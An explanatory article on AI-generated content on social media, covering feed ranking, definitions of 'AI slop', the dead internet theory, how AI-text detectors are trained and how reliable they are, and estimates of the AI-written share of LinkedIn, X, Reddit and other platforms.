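# AI-generated content on social media and its effect on human participation

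## What counts as AI-generated content, and what counts as taking part

AI-generated content on social media is text, images, audio and video that a generative model produces and a person or program publishes on a platform such as LinkedIn, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X. A generative model is software that developers train on very large collections of human-made material so that it can produce new material of a similar kind from a short written instruction, called a prompt. These tools came into wide public use in 2022, first image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and then, late in the year, the chatbot ChatGPT. Their output now makes up a large part of what people see on some platforms, especially LinkedIn.

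Many users believe that AI-generated content is driving people out of public conversation online. Testing that belief requires clear definitions, because people often use "AI content", "bots" and "slop" interchangeably and treat "engagement" as the same thing as taking part.

### How a feed chooses posts, and what a post costs

Early social networks mostly showed people the newest posts from accounts they followed. A recommendation feed is instead a list that software ranks for each user at each visit, and much of it can come from strangers. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest example to describe because its owner publishes the code. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, dated the release to 20 January 2026. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the code's public repository, the feed draws on posts from followed accounts and on posts that a retrieval model finds across the rest of the platform.

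The process starts from the user's own record. As ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* sets out the steps, the system fetches what the user recently liked, replied to and reposted, collects candidate posts, attaches further data to each, removes the ineligible ones, scores the remainder and picks the top. For the scoring, a model predicts how likely this user is to react to this post in each of several ways, and the system adds up the predictions with a weight on each:

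score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(repost) × P(repost) + …

The weights matter a great deal. When Twitter released an earlier version in 2023, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, drew attention to a file which, taken at face value, valued a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered at 75. One reply was therefore worth 54 likes. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, against 2% and 1% for post B. Measured in retweets, A scores 0.077 and B scores 0.28, so the post that fewer people will like ranks far higher. (These are the 2023 weights. The current ones may well differ.)

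A formula of this kind does not include who made the post. Origin affects the ranking only if it changes the predicted reactions or if the platform adds a separate rule about it. Facebook's vice-president of product said that the company treats AI slop like human-made content in its feed, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about such material.

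Generative models reduce the work of making content to feed into the ranking. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Slop Matters* that this makes it worthwhile to serve niche demand. Most of what somebody would watch or read has too small an audience to justify making it unless the work is almost effortless. The argument comes from economic theory, and Kommers and colleagues measured no prices, but the mechanism is simple. Someone who spends two days on a video needs a fair chance that it will find viewers, but at two minutes per video they can post hundreds that fail and rely on the feed to surface one that works.

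### Who made it, who runs the account, and is it any good?

Three separate questions hide inside the complaint that a feed is "full of AI".

In an **AI-generated post**, a generative model produced all or almost all of the text, image or video, whoever published it. In an **AI-assisted post**, a person produced the first draft and a model then edited or extended it, or the reverse. An **automated account** posts or replies without a person approving each item, though people may have made everything it posts. **AI slop** is AI-generated content that someone judges to be low in effort or value, usually produced in bulk. Not all AI-generated posts are slop, and readers may disagree about which ones are.

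Four cases show how far the answers can come apart.

| Case | What made the content? | Does a person approve each item? | Is it any good? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-native speaker has a model polish a true story | A person, then a model | Yes | Quite possibly | AI-assisted post |
| A bot reposts human photographs | People | No | As good as the photographs | Automated account, no AI-generated post |
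| A person publishes fifty generated videos a day | A model | Yes, if the person checks each one | Many viewers would say no | AI-generated posts, probably AI slop |
| An automated comment appears under a human post | Usually a model | No | Rarely | Automated account, AI-generated comment, human post |

The non-native speaker is the hardest of these cases to classify. If the model rewrites every sentence, almost none of the final wording is the author's, though the events and the order of telling still are. The classification depends on the draft: a post is AI-assisted if the person wrote the story out, even clumsily, and AI-generated if they only typed "write something moving about my first job". There is a continuum between the two, including drafts that are a page of notes or a paragraph of facts in another language, so any dividing line will be somewhat arbitrary. The finished text may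 also look the same in both cases, so people who sort posts by reading them may be unable to tell which kind they have.

"Bot" is a poor synonym for "AI". The photograph bot, for example, needs no generative model, and programs like it are much older than ChatGPT. Its posts may be a nuisance, but they are not AI slop, because no model made them.

The verdict on the fifty videos depends on more than their number. Fifty short clips that each teach a different Welsh word might please the people who asked for them. The account is not automated as long as its owner looks at each clip before posting it. If the owner has a script upload the clips and stops looking at them, the account becomes automated, even though the videos are the same.

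As the comment case shows, these labels apply to individual items. A thread can have a human post followed by forty machine replies. Even those replies may not be AI-generated, since a program that pastes "Great insight!" under every post is automated but not generative.

### What people mean by "slop"

Li and Banks trace the word "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. It later came to mean animal feed and refuse. By the 2010s, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were applying it to films and other culture that they thought lazy and interchangeable, and after image generators came out in 2022, they applied it to AI pictures. The programmer Simon Willison helped popularize the term. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) compared it with "spam" and reserved it for material that is generated mindlessly and pushed on people who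 did not ask for it. He said explicitly that plenty of AI-generated content is not slop. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content that AI produces, usually in quantity (Fortune, 2025).

People generally agree that slop is low quality, but they disagree about which texts are slop. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three professional copy-editors whether each of 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries struck them as slop. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. A second statistic, which is more reliable when one answer is much rarer than the other, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, still poor to fair. The editors agreed much more about which passages bothered them. Between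 64% and 80% of the passages they marked overlapped, depending on the pair. So people can often pick out the same bad passages and still disagree about whether the whole text is slop. Shaib and colleagues also note that human writing can read as slop. The study did not test social media posts, but there is little reason to expect them to be easier to judge, and any estimate of the share of slop in a feed will depend heavily on who did the judging.

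Kommers and colleagues doubt that a sharp boundary exists. Instead, they offer three typical features: apparent competence with little substance, far less effort than making the same thing without AI, and suitability for mass production. They also think critics dismiss the category too quickly, as earlier critics dismissed popular songs and magazine illustration.

Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments by ordinary users in six Reddit communities, all containing the phrase "AI slop" and dated between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted what people said into themes, and an item could fall under more than one.

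- Defects in the content itself came up most, in 305 items. Users complained about melted or merged bodies (108), about cruelty and other moral offences in the clips, often involving animals (92), and about plots that made no sense (63).
- In 110 items the target was the platform: feeds full of repeats, "not interested" buttons that seemed to do nothing, likes that looked purchased or automated.
- Resistance appeared in 103, from blaming named executives to deleting years of viewing history in the hope of a cleaner feed.
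- Entertainment accounted for 80. In 68 of these people said that they enjoyed the stuff, sometimes guiltily.

Li and Banks derive from this a definition of slop that goes beyond poor quality. For these users, slop is AI-generated content that has built-in defects, spreads partly because of how platforms work, and draws disagreement from its audience about its value.

A smaller group of comments does not separate quality from origin. In 35 items, users objected to content because a machine had made it, regardless of how it looked. Some asked for a human artist to redraw an AI image even though they approved of its message. For these users, "AI slop" means nearly the same as "AI-generated", and no improvement in the models would satisfy them. Their position is coherent, but a word used this way can't help distinguish objections to quality from objections to origin, so it is better to keep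 the narrower sense.

The sample leans towards critics. People who write "AI slop" in a forum devoted to the subject have usually made up their minds, while those who like the videos and call them "funny cat videos" are missing from the data. I expect enjoyment is more common than the sample suggests, perhaps much more common. One researcher did the initial coding and a second reviewed it. The communities were mostly about images and video, so the study is of little use for understanding the written posts typical of LinkedIn.

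### Taking part, and being counted

**Participation** means publishing posts, commenting and sharing, as opposed to reading or watching. The natural way to measure it is by the number of people who do it. **Engagement** means the reactions, comments, shares and watch time that a post receives, which platforms count in events.

Engagement and participation overlap, since a human comment counts as both, and this is probably why they get confused. But watch time and likes raise engagement even when nobody writes anything. Li and Banks describe one generated video, a melodrama about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one, that had drawn 186.5 million views. The view count alone doesn't show whether any viewer commented.

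Automated accounts widen the gap between engagement and participation. If 100 people in a group each leave one comment in March, and only 60 do in April while automated accounts add 80, the total rises from 100 to 140. Engagement is up by 40% while participation is down by 40%. A few very active people could produce the same pattern without any bots. Anger can also produce it. Li and Banks point out that a hostile reply or a mocking repost counts toward a post's ranking much as praise does.

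The opposite can also happen. If cheap tools bring in thousands of new posters while the audience's time stays fixed, more people take part and the average post gets less attention. Under this definition, the person who posts fifty videos a day counts as one participant. The non-native speaker may be taking part only because a model made it possible, which is a good reason not to assume that AI lowers participation.

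### The dead Internet theory

The "dead internet theory", the fear that machines have replaced people online, predates ChatGPT. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey paper, traces the idea to forum discussions of the late 2010s and early 2020s. Its best-known statement is a 2021 post by IlluminatiPirate on the forum Agora Road. The post dated the death of the internet to 2016 or 2017 and accused the US government of using AI to deceive the whole world's population, according to The Swaddle's *What the ‘Dead Internet Theory’ Predicted About the Future of Digital Life*. Later that year, Kaitlyn Tiffany introduced the theory to general readers in The Atlantic's *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*. She opened with Twitter accounts that had similar names and pictures, posted slight variations on "i hate texting" and collected between 16,000 and 48,000 likes apiece.

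The theory claims that automated activity makes up much of what looks like human life online, and that some powerful actor arranged this to control people. The first claim is much better supported. The "i hate texting" accounts are some evidence of copying, and perhaps of automation, but they are no evidence of a government plan. People can accept the first claim and reject the second, and by 2025 prominent people in the industry were doing roughly that. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, quotes Ohanian blaming bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop", and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, remarking on how many Twitter accounts language models now seemed to run.

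The bot traffic figures usually cited as evidence of AI-generated content on social media are weaker evidence than they look. Rogelberg cites the network company Cloudflare for the estimate that bots produced nearly a third of internet traffic over a year, and the security firm Imperva for a figure of nearly half. Traffic means requests to websites. A program that indexes pages for a search engine, or copies them to train a model, makes many requests without posting anything. Half of all traffic could therefore be automated even if people wrote every post in a given feed. Human traffic can also carry AI-generated content, as when a person pastes a chatbot's essay into LinkedIn by hand.

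## How software detects AI-written text

Somebody who reads a finished post usually can't find out how its author made it. Estimates of how many posts are AI-generated therefore depend on a **detector**, software that estimates from the content alone whether a model produced it. (Watermarks and provenance metadata work differently, since the tool that makes the content has to add them.)

Software can detect AI-written text because language models use certain words and sentence patterns unusually often. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) compared recent English-language web pages with a snapshot from 2023 and found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent. A trained detector combines many weak signals in word choice and sentence structure, most of which nobody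 could name. A rule that flagged every post containing an em dash would be useless, because people use them too.

### From paired texts to a score

EditLens is a good detector to take apart, because its makers published the method along with the model and because researchers have since run it on LinkedIn posts. Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI detection, developed it with academics. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, describe the training, which goes roughly like this:

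1. Collect human writing from before 2022. They used product reviews, news articles, short stories and educational web pages.
2. Have a language model write a counterpart to each human text. This gives pairs in which one text is human and the other is AI-generated.
3. Have models edit the human texts as well, following instructions that range from fixing the grammar to rewriting everything in different words. The team collected 303 such instructions.
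4. Measure how far each edited text has moved from its original. One of their two measures converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and takes the cosine distance between the lists, which is 0 for identical texts.
5. Sort the results into ordered classes. A distance below 0.03 counted as still human and one above 0.15 as fully AI-generated, and they cut the range between into four, five or six steps.
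6. Train a language model to predict the class from the edited text alone.

The pairing in step 2 keeps the classifier from relying on differences in subject matter. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were news, the classifier could do well by learning to recognise restaurant reviews. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a refinement for Pangram's commercial detector called hard negative mining. The developers look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, generate AI counterparts to them, and train the classifier again on these pairs.

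Step 6 matters because nobody who scans a feed has the author's first draft. The original text is necessary only for training.

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, ran a small open version of EditLens on LinkedIn posts. It gives each post a probability for each of four classes, from 0 (human-written) to 3 (AI-generated), and the score is the average class divided by three:

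score = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃) / 3

A post with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the four classes, in order from "entirely human" to "entirely AI", scores 0.67. The score is not the fraction of words that a model wrote. A post scores 0.5 if the detector splits its probability equally between the two middle classes, which suggests moderate editing, or between "entirely human" and "entirely AI", which suggests that the result is inconclusive.

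Someone has to choose the threshold score at which a detector labels a text as AI-written. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) follow the usual procedure in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They trained detectors on scientific abstracts, ran them on about 31,000 other abstracts from before ChatGPT, and set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of these human-written texts.

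That 1% is the **false-positive rate**, the fraction of human-made items that a detector wrongly flags as AI. **Sensitivity** is the fraction of AI-made items that it correctly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a developer can get a very low false-positive rate by letting the detector miss more AI-made items. Readers therefore need both numbers to judge a detector.

### Short posts and edited posts

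A detector that combines weak signals needs enough text to find them. "Congratulations on the new role!" contains almost nothing that would distinguish a person from a model. Wu and colleagues dropped every post under 50 words, and Pangram used the same cut-off for its own count of social media posts, according to PPC Land. About 29% of the 1.4 million recent LinkedIn posts that Wu and colleagues collected were too short, so their results don't cover one-line posts. Most comments are probably too short to score as well.

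Edited text is harder to classify because the right answer is unclear. When a model rephrases every sentence of a person's draft, each sentence has two authors, so there is no boundary to find as there would be if they had written separate paragraphs. Thai and colleagues found that an earlier Pangram detector nearly always gave such texts a score close to 0 or 1, whereas EditLens scores rose gradually with the amount of polishing. When human experts revised AI-generated texts, the EditLens score fell in 89% of cases, by 0.33 on average.

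Even a good overall score doesn't show how AI edits are spread through a text. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that two texts can have the same overall amount of AI editing when a model heavily changed a few passages in one and lightly edited all of the other. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that AI-edited text has a less regular style than AI-written text, though some words still stand out. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text.

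Differing definitions of AI-written text also complicate detection. One benchmark counts a text as AI prose after a model has changed about 2% of the words, while Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after heavier editing. If a non-native speaker has a model polish a true story, the result may depend on which definition the detector's makers chose.

### Two very different false-positive rates

Pangram states a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, for its commercial model Pangram 3, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. Wu and colleagues found a far higher rate for the open EditLens model when they tested it on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from October 2012 to March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. EditLens classified 6.56% of the posts, about 7,200, as "AI-generated", its top class. It classified only 41.9% as "human-written", its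 lowest class, and just over half fell into the two classes between.

The two figures are compatible because they describe different models and settings. The LinkedIn study used a compressed 3-billion-parameter model and treated text in its most AI-like class as AI-generated, without tuning a threshold to keep false flags rare. The paper also cites 90% accuracy for EditLens at telling human, edited and AI-generated text apart, but Thai and colleagues obtained that result with a model eight times as large.

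The cleanest comparison is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, for which Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of detector on the same material. Out of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, the open model flagged 1,593 as AI-generated or AI-edited. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2, neither of which was among the 1,593. So most of the gap comes from the detectors and how people set them up, and very little from real machine text in old pages.

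The kind of text also matters. Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that the same small open model gave only about 1% of pre-ChatGPT web pages a score of 0.2 or more, the cutoff for flagging a page. The old LinkedIn posts averaged 0.39, so Pew's cutoff would have flagged a typical one. LinkedIn's upbeat professional prose may have resembled chatbot prose before chatbots existed. The compressed model may also have shifted the scores, and neither study separates these explanations.

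### How often is a flag right?

A false-positive rate gives the chance that a human post gets a flag. Someone looking at a flagged post wants the reverse, the chance that a flagged post is AI-generated, and this also depends on how common AI-generated posts are. Bayes' rule connects the two. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *a* the AI share, then

P(AI-generated | flagged) = *s* × *a* / (*s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

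The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common AI-generated posts are. If 40% of 10,000 posts are AI-generated, a detector with an assumed sensitivity of 90% flags 3,600 of those 4,000. At a false-positive rate of 6.56%, it also flags 394 of the 6,000 human posts, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only 3% of the posts are AI-generated, the same detector flags 270 of the 300 AI-generated posts and 636 of the 9,700 human posts, so about 30% of its flags are correct.

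| False-positive rate | AI share | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.56% | 40% | 3,600 | 394 | 90% |
| 6.56% | 3% | 270 | 636 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 3,600 | about 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 270 | about 1 | 99.6% |

The 90% sensitivity is an assumption, but when AI posts are rare, it matters much less than the false-positive rate. If sensitivity were 60% in the second row, 22% of flags would be correct instead of 30%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% raises the share of correct flags to more than 99%.

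Sensitivity matters more for posts that get no flag. If 40% of posts are AI-generated and the detector catches only a fifth of those, about 35% of the unflagged posts are still AI-generated, so the lack of a flag provides almost no evidence that a person wrote the post.

### What independent tests have found

The best commercial detectors do about as well on human writing as Pangram says. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported on an audit of three commercial tools, which all had false positive rates under 1%, with Pangram's close to zero. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 old scientific abstracts through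 Pangram, which flagged one.

The largest of these tests comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts. (One of the team works at Pangram, so this test is not fully independent.)

A detector that makes no errors on a sample may still have an error rate above zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on that rate at about three divided by the number of texts, which is 0.6% for Epoch AI's sample and 0.03% for the one Desai and colleagues used. Only the second sample comes close to confirming a rate like 0.01%. None of these tests used LinkedIn posts, and the open model's results on those posts are a reason to run a test that does.

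Not every detector performs as well as the leading products. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, some tools recognised all the human texts and others got them all wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

Results on AI text vary far more, and most of the variation comes from how the testers produced it. Epoch AI gave three models a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and the detectors missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When it instead showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest kind, with about a quarter of the imitations getting past each tool. (Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would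 lower Pangram's figure to 6%.)

AI-generated text can be even harder to detect when a model rewrites a human text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models reduce published abstracts to key points and then expand the points into new abstracts. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, found that Pangram 4.1 detected about 97% of fully AI-generated texts. The two studies tested different versions of Pangram on very different tasks, so their results are compatible. Asking a model to turn notes into a LinkedIn post is arguably closer to the rewriting test.

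Detectors can also fail when a new model is released. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors only on a company's earlier models, the detectors usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites, but they caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer. Both models' vocabulary differed sharply from that of their predecessors. A detector's accuracy can therefore hold for a year and then drop within a week, and a published accuracy figure applies only to the models tested.

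Tools called "humanizers" reword AI text to make it seem human-written. They make some detectors much less accurate but barely affect the best ones.

Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged human writing more often when the writers were non-native English speakers. Emi and Spero reported no such bias in Pangram, but they were testing their own company's product. This matters for any comparison of LinkedIn users between countries. Wu and colleagues found higher average scores for authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than for authors in the United States and Britain. Those authors may well use AI more, but a detector that scores second-language English slightly higher would produce the same pattern.

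### Can people tell without software?

Most people can't reliably tell AI-generated text from human text, according to Wu and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments. Practice seems to help a lot. Thai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Russell and others in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing were accurate detectors. Thai and colleagues also hired three people with daily exposure to AI text to judge which of two AI-edited versions of a passage a model had changed more. The judges' choices agreed fairly well with the automatic measures, but they could see the human original, which people reading a social media feed can't.

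Ordinary readers tend to rely on one or two tells, such as the em dash. This catches careless AI text, but it also wrongly flags some human writing and misses AI text without those tells. A reader's confidence that a feed is "all ChatGPT now" is therefore poor evidence about the feed, although it may still affect how that reader behaves.

General chatbots can now detect AI-written text almost as well as specialised software. In May 2026, the magazine Granta was widely mocked for asking the chatbot Claude about a prize-winning story that readers had accused of being AI-written. Desai and colleagues tested 72 language models, giving each a simple prompt and one document at a time. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On fully human and fully AI-generated text, the best models now match the specialised detector Pangram.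 Readers with access to a good chatbot can therefore check a post instead of guessing.

### Counting posts and accusing authors

Detectors are much better at estimating the share of AI-written text across many posts than at judging a single post. If researchers know how often a detector misclassifies posts, they can correct the estimate for those errors. Pew ran 62,370 web pages through both the open model and Pangram's commercial one. The two disagreed on about 4% of pages but gave similar totals and the same upward trend. The correction requires error rates measured on the same kind of text. Visokay and colleagues set the open model's threshold to flag 1% of human benchmark texts, but it then flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language.

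Disagreement between detectors is a serious problem when one is used to accuse an individual author. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had flagged, and the two disagreed on 118. That much disagreement can be acceptable in an estimate for a whole newspaper, but for each of those 118 articles, whether the reporter was accused of using AI would depend on which detector the editor used.

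Checking more of a person's writing raises the chance of a false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for single essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates per applicant, because each applicant submitted several essays. At a false-positive rate of 6.56% per post, someone who writes ten posts without AI would have a 49% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a person's style carries over from post to post, so some people would rarely be flagged while a few would be flagged constantly.

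Institutions act on detectors' results anyway. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened submissions to one of its tracks with the detector Pangram and rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. In October the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of its text as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

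With a false-positive rate near 0.01%, a flag on a long English text is strong evidence that a model produced much of the wording. It is weaker evidence about what the author contributed. A non-native speaker's story that a model polished could get the same flag as a post that a model wrote from a one-sentence prompt. Desai and colleagues had their models judge separately who supplied the ideas, and Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person for 99% of the texts in which a model had written or reworked human ideas. A detector's score alone doesn't provide that information, so an accuser would do better to ask for the author's notes or an early draft.

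## How much of what people see is AI-generated

Four recent measurements put the AI share of LinkedIn posts between 23% and 81%. Most of the gap comes from differences in which posts were collected, when they were collected, and how much help from a model made a post count as AI. Other platforms have lower shares, and there is much less evidence on images and video than on text.

### Four figures for LinkedIn

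The highest figure comes from Originality.ai, whose detector classed 4,061 of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts, or 81.2%, as "Likely AI" (Gillham, 2026, *LinkedIn AI Content Study*). The company ran 90 searches on nine topics and took ten pages of results from each search. It removed duplicates, posts with the wrong date and posts under 100 words, and picked the final 5,000 before looking at any scores.

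Two more figures come from browser extensions that check posts as users scroll. Pangram launched one in April 2026 and collected results from users who agreed to share them. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that the extension classified more than 40% of longer LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated. The Decoder gives the breakdown as 41% of posts over 250 words and 30% of posts between 50 and 250 words. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports a figure of 42% for LinkedIn from July to October, based on AI Vision, a similar feature in GPTZero's extension.

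The lowest figure comes from an academic study by Wu and colleagues, in which the small open EditLens model put 23.16% of the LinkedIn posts they studied in its top class.

| Detector | Which posts | Length | Period | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 5,000 search results on nine topics | 100 words or more | July 2026 | "Likely AI", with a "15% AI Allowance" | 81.2% |
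| Pangram 3.3 | Posts seen by extension users | Over 250 words | April to June 2026 | "Fully AI-generated" | 41% |
| GPTZero | Posts seen by extension users | All scanned posts together | July to October 2026 | "AI", as opposed to "mixed" or "human" | 42% |
| EditLens (open, 3 billion parameters) | Posts from a commercial database | 50 words or more | June 2025 to February 2026 | Top class of four | 23.2% |

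### Why the figures differ

Different thresholds are probably the main reason the 81% and 41% figures differ. Pangram and GPTZero put mixed texts in a separate category, so their figures cover only posts that seem to be entirely AI-written. Originality.ai's "15% AI Allowance" suggests that a post could count as AI when only a modest part of it seemed AI-written. A post that a person drafted and a model polished might therefore count in the 81% but not in the 41%.

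In the academic data, the AI share depends heavily on the threshold. EditLens put 23.16% of the recent posts in its top class, 15.3% in its lowest, "human-written", and the other 61.5% in between. Counting every post above the lowest class as AI would raise the share from 23.16% to 84.7%, slightly more than Originality.ai's figure. That would be badly inflated, because 58.1% of the posts from before ChatGPT also landed above the lowest class.

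The choice of topics matters too, because some subjects attract more AI writing than others. Wu and colleagues compared the fifth of authors with the highest AI scores against the fifth with the lowest. The high scorers wrote more about labour and employment (18.9% of their posts against 12.3%) and much less about politics (1.6% against 5.9%). Originality.ai found its posts by searching for nine topics, and a different nine could have given a noticeably different result. Gillham accepts that the sample is narrower than a feed and defends it as easier to repeat from month to month. Originality.ai had reported 53.7% in January 2026, but PPC Land notes that this came from 3,368 posts by 99 influential profiles, so the two figures can't show how fast the share grew.

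Post length explains a smaller part of the gap. Pangram's figure rises from 30% in its shorter length band to 41% for posts over 250 words, and a 100-word minimum would exclude many short human posts. But 41% is still well below Originality.ai's 81%, so the minimum can't explain the whole gap.

The academic figure is so low partly because its sample ended in February. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that the LinkedIn share in GPTZero's data rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, across more than 10 million posts. If the share was climbing that quickly, an average over the nine months to February should be well below the July figure.

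False positives alone are unlikely to explain Originality.ai's result. Its detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of the human passages in Epoch AI's test. If 60% of LinkedIn posts were human and the same error rate applied, false positives would add about 2 percentage points to the measured AI share. The error rate could be much higher on LinkedIn prose, as it was for EditLens, but it would have to be at least 68% for a true AI share of 40% to be measured as 81%.

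Detectors also differ more on short texts. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram mostly kept its accuracy on passages under 50 words, while results for the other detectors, including GPTZero, varied from case to case.

Three of the four figures come from firms that sell detectors, and high figures can help them advertise. GPTZero's *AI Vision* page displays a countdown to the day when the internet will be "100% AI" and suggests that LinkedIn could get nearly there by 2031. This assumes that current growth continues, but GPTZero's LinkedIn figure was 42% both in July and for July to October as a whole. The firms' commercial interest is a reason to check their methods, but it doesn't make their measurements wrong, and they also publish low figures for Reddit. The academic study isn't fully independent either, since Pangram helped to build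 EditLens. Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector*, an extension for an academic study of X and LinkedIn feeds, could provide a useful check.

Pangram's 41% and GPTZero's 42% are close but not directly comparable, because Pangram's covers only posts over 250 words. Its figure for shorter posts is 30%. Between 30% and 42% of the LinkedIn posts these users saw in mid-2026 were probably fully AI-generated, and many others were probably written with some help from AI.

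### Correcting a measured share

Researchers who know a detector's error rates can work backwards from its raw count to the true share. With *a*, *s* and *f* again standing for the AI share, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, the flagged share *q* is

*q* = *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the academic LinkedIn sample, *q* is 23.16% and *f* is 6.56%, the rate on posts from before ChatGPT. Nobody has measured the sensitivity on LinkedIn posts, so take 90% as an assumption:

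*a* = (0.2316 − 0.0656) / (0.90 − 0.0656) = 0.1660 / 0.8344 ≈ 0.20

About 20% of the posts would then be AI-generated. This estimate changes fairly little if the assumed sensitivity is wrong, falling to 18% at perfect sensitivity and rising to 26% at 70%.

The false-positive rate is given to two decimal places, but it is less certain than that. The old posts came from a different data provider, and people may have picked up phrases from chatbots since those posts were written, which would make human posts look more like AI. If the false-positive rate today were 10%, the corrected share would be 16%.

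If a detector almost never flags human writing, *f* is close to zero and the formula reduces to *q* / *s*, which raises the measured share. If Pangram caught 90% of the fully AI-generated posts over 250 words, its 41% would become about 46%.

The formula is unreliable when a detector can't separate the two groups. The looser count treats any post above EditLens's lowest class as AI-generated or AI-assisted, which makes *q* 84.7% and *f* 58.1%. The corrected share is then 63% at perfect sensitivity and 83% at 90% sensitivity. A 10-point change in assumed sensitivity moves the result by 20 points because the denominator is so small. These figures make Originality.ai's 81% less implausible as an estimate of how many posts a model wrote or edited, but they don't support it as an estimate of how many a model wrote outright.

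### Other platforms

Pangram and GPTZero are the best sources for comparing platforms, because each firm ran one detector across several of them.

| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, all scanned posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Facebook | not covered | not covered | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | 17% |
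| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | not covered | not covered | about 5% |

GPTZero's figures for Medium and Substack come from its live page in September 2026, and the other figures in that column cover July to October. AI Vision reads only text, so the YouTube figure doesn't measure how many videos are AI-generated.

Both firms rank LinkedIn highest for AI-generated content and Reddit near the bottom. Spero finds it surprising that people use AI more freely on a site where they post under their real names than on anonymous ones. Facebook has the second-highest share in GPTZero's data, at 25%, but Pangram's study did not include it.

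On X, which hosts long articles as well as ordinary posts, the share of AI-generated content depends heavily on the format. Pangram classed 23.9% of the articles as fully AI-generated, 22.9% as AI-assisted or mixed, and just over half as fully human. Across everything it scanned on X, it classed about 10% as fully AI-generated.

Reddit's low figure comes from its replies, which made up 72% of the Reddit items that Pangram scanned and were 98.1% human. Of the opening posts, 11.6% were AI-generated, slightly more than on X. An opening post was still 5.25 times as likely to be AI-generated as a reply of similar length, so length doesn't explain the difference between posts and replies. People therefore write most of what someone reads in a Reddit thread, even when the opening post is AI-generated.

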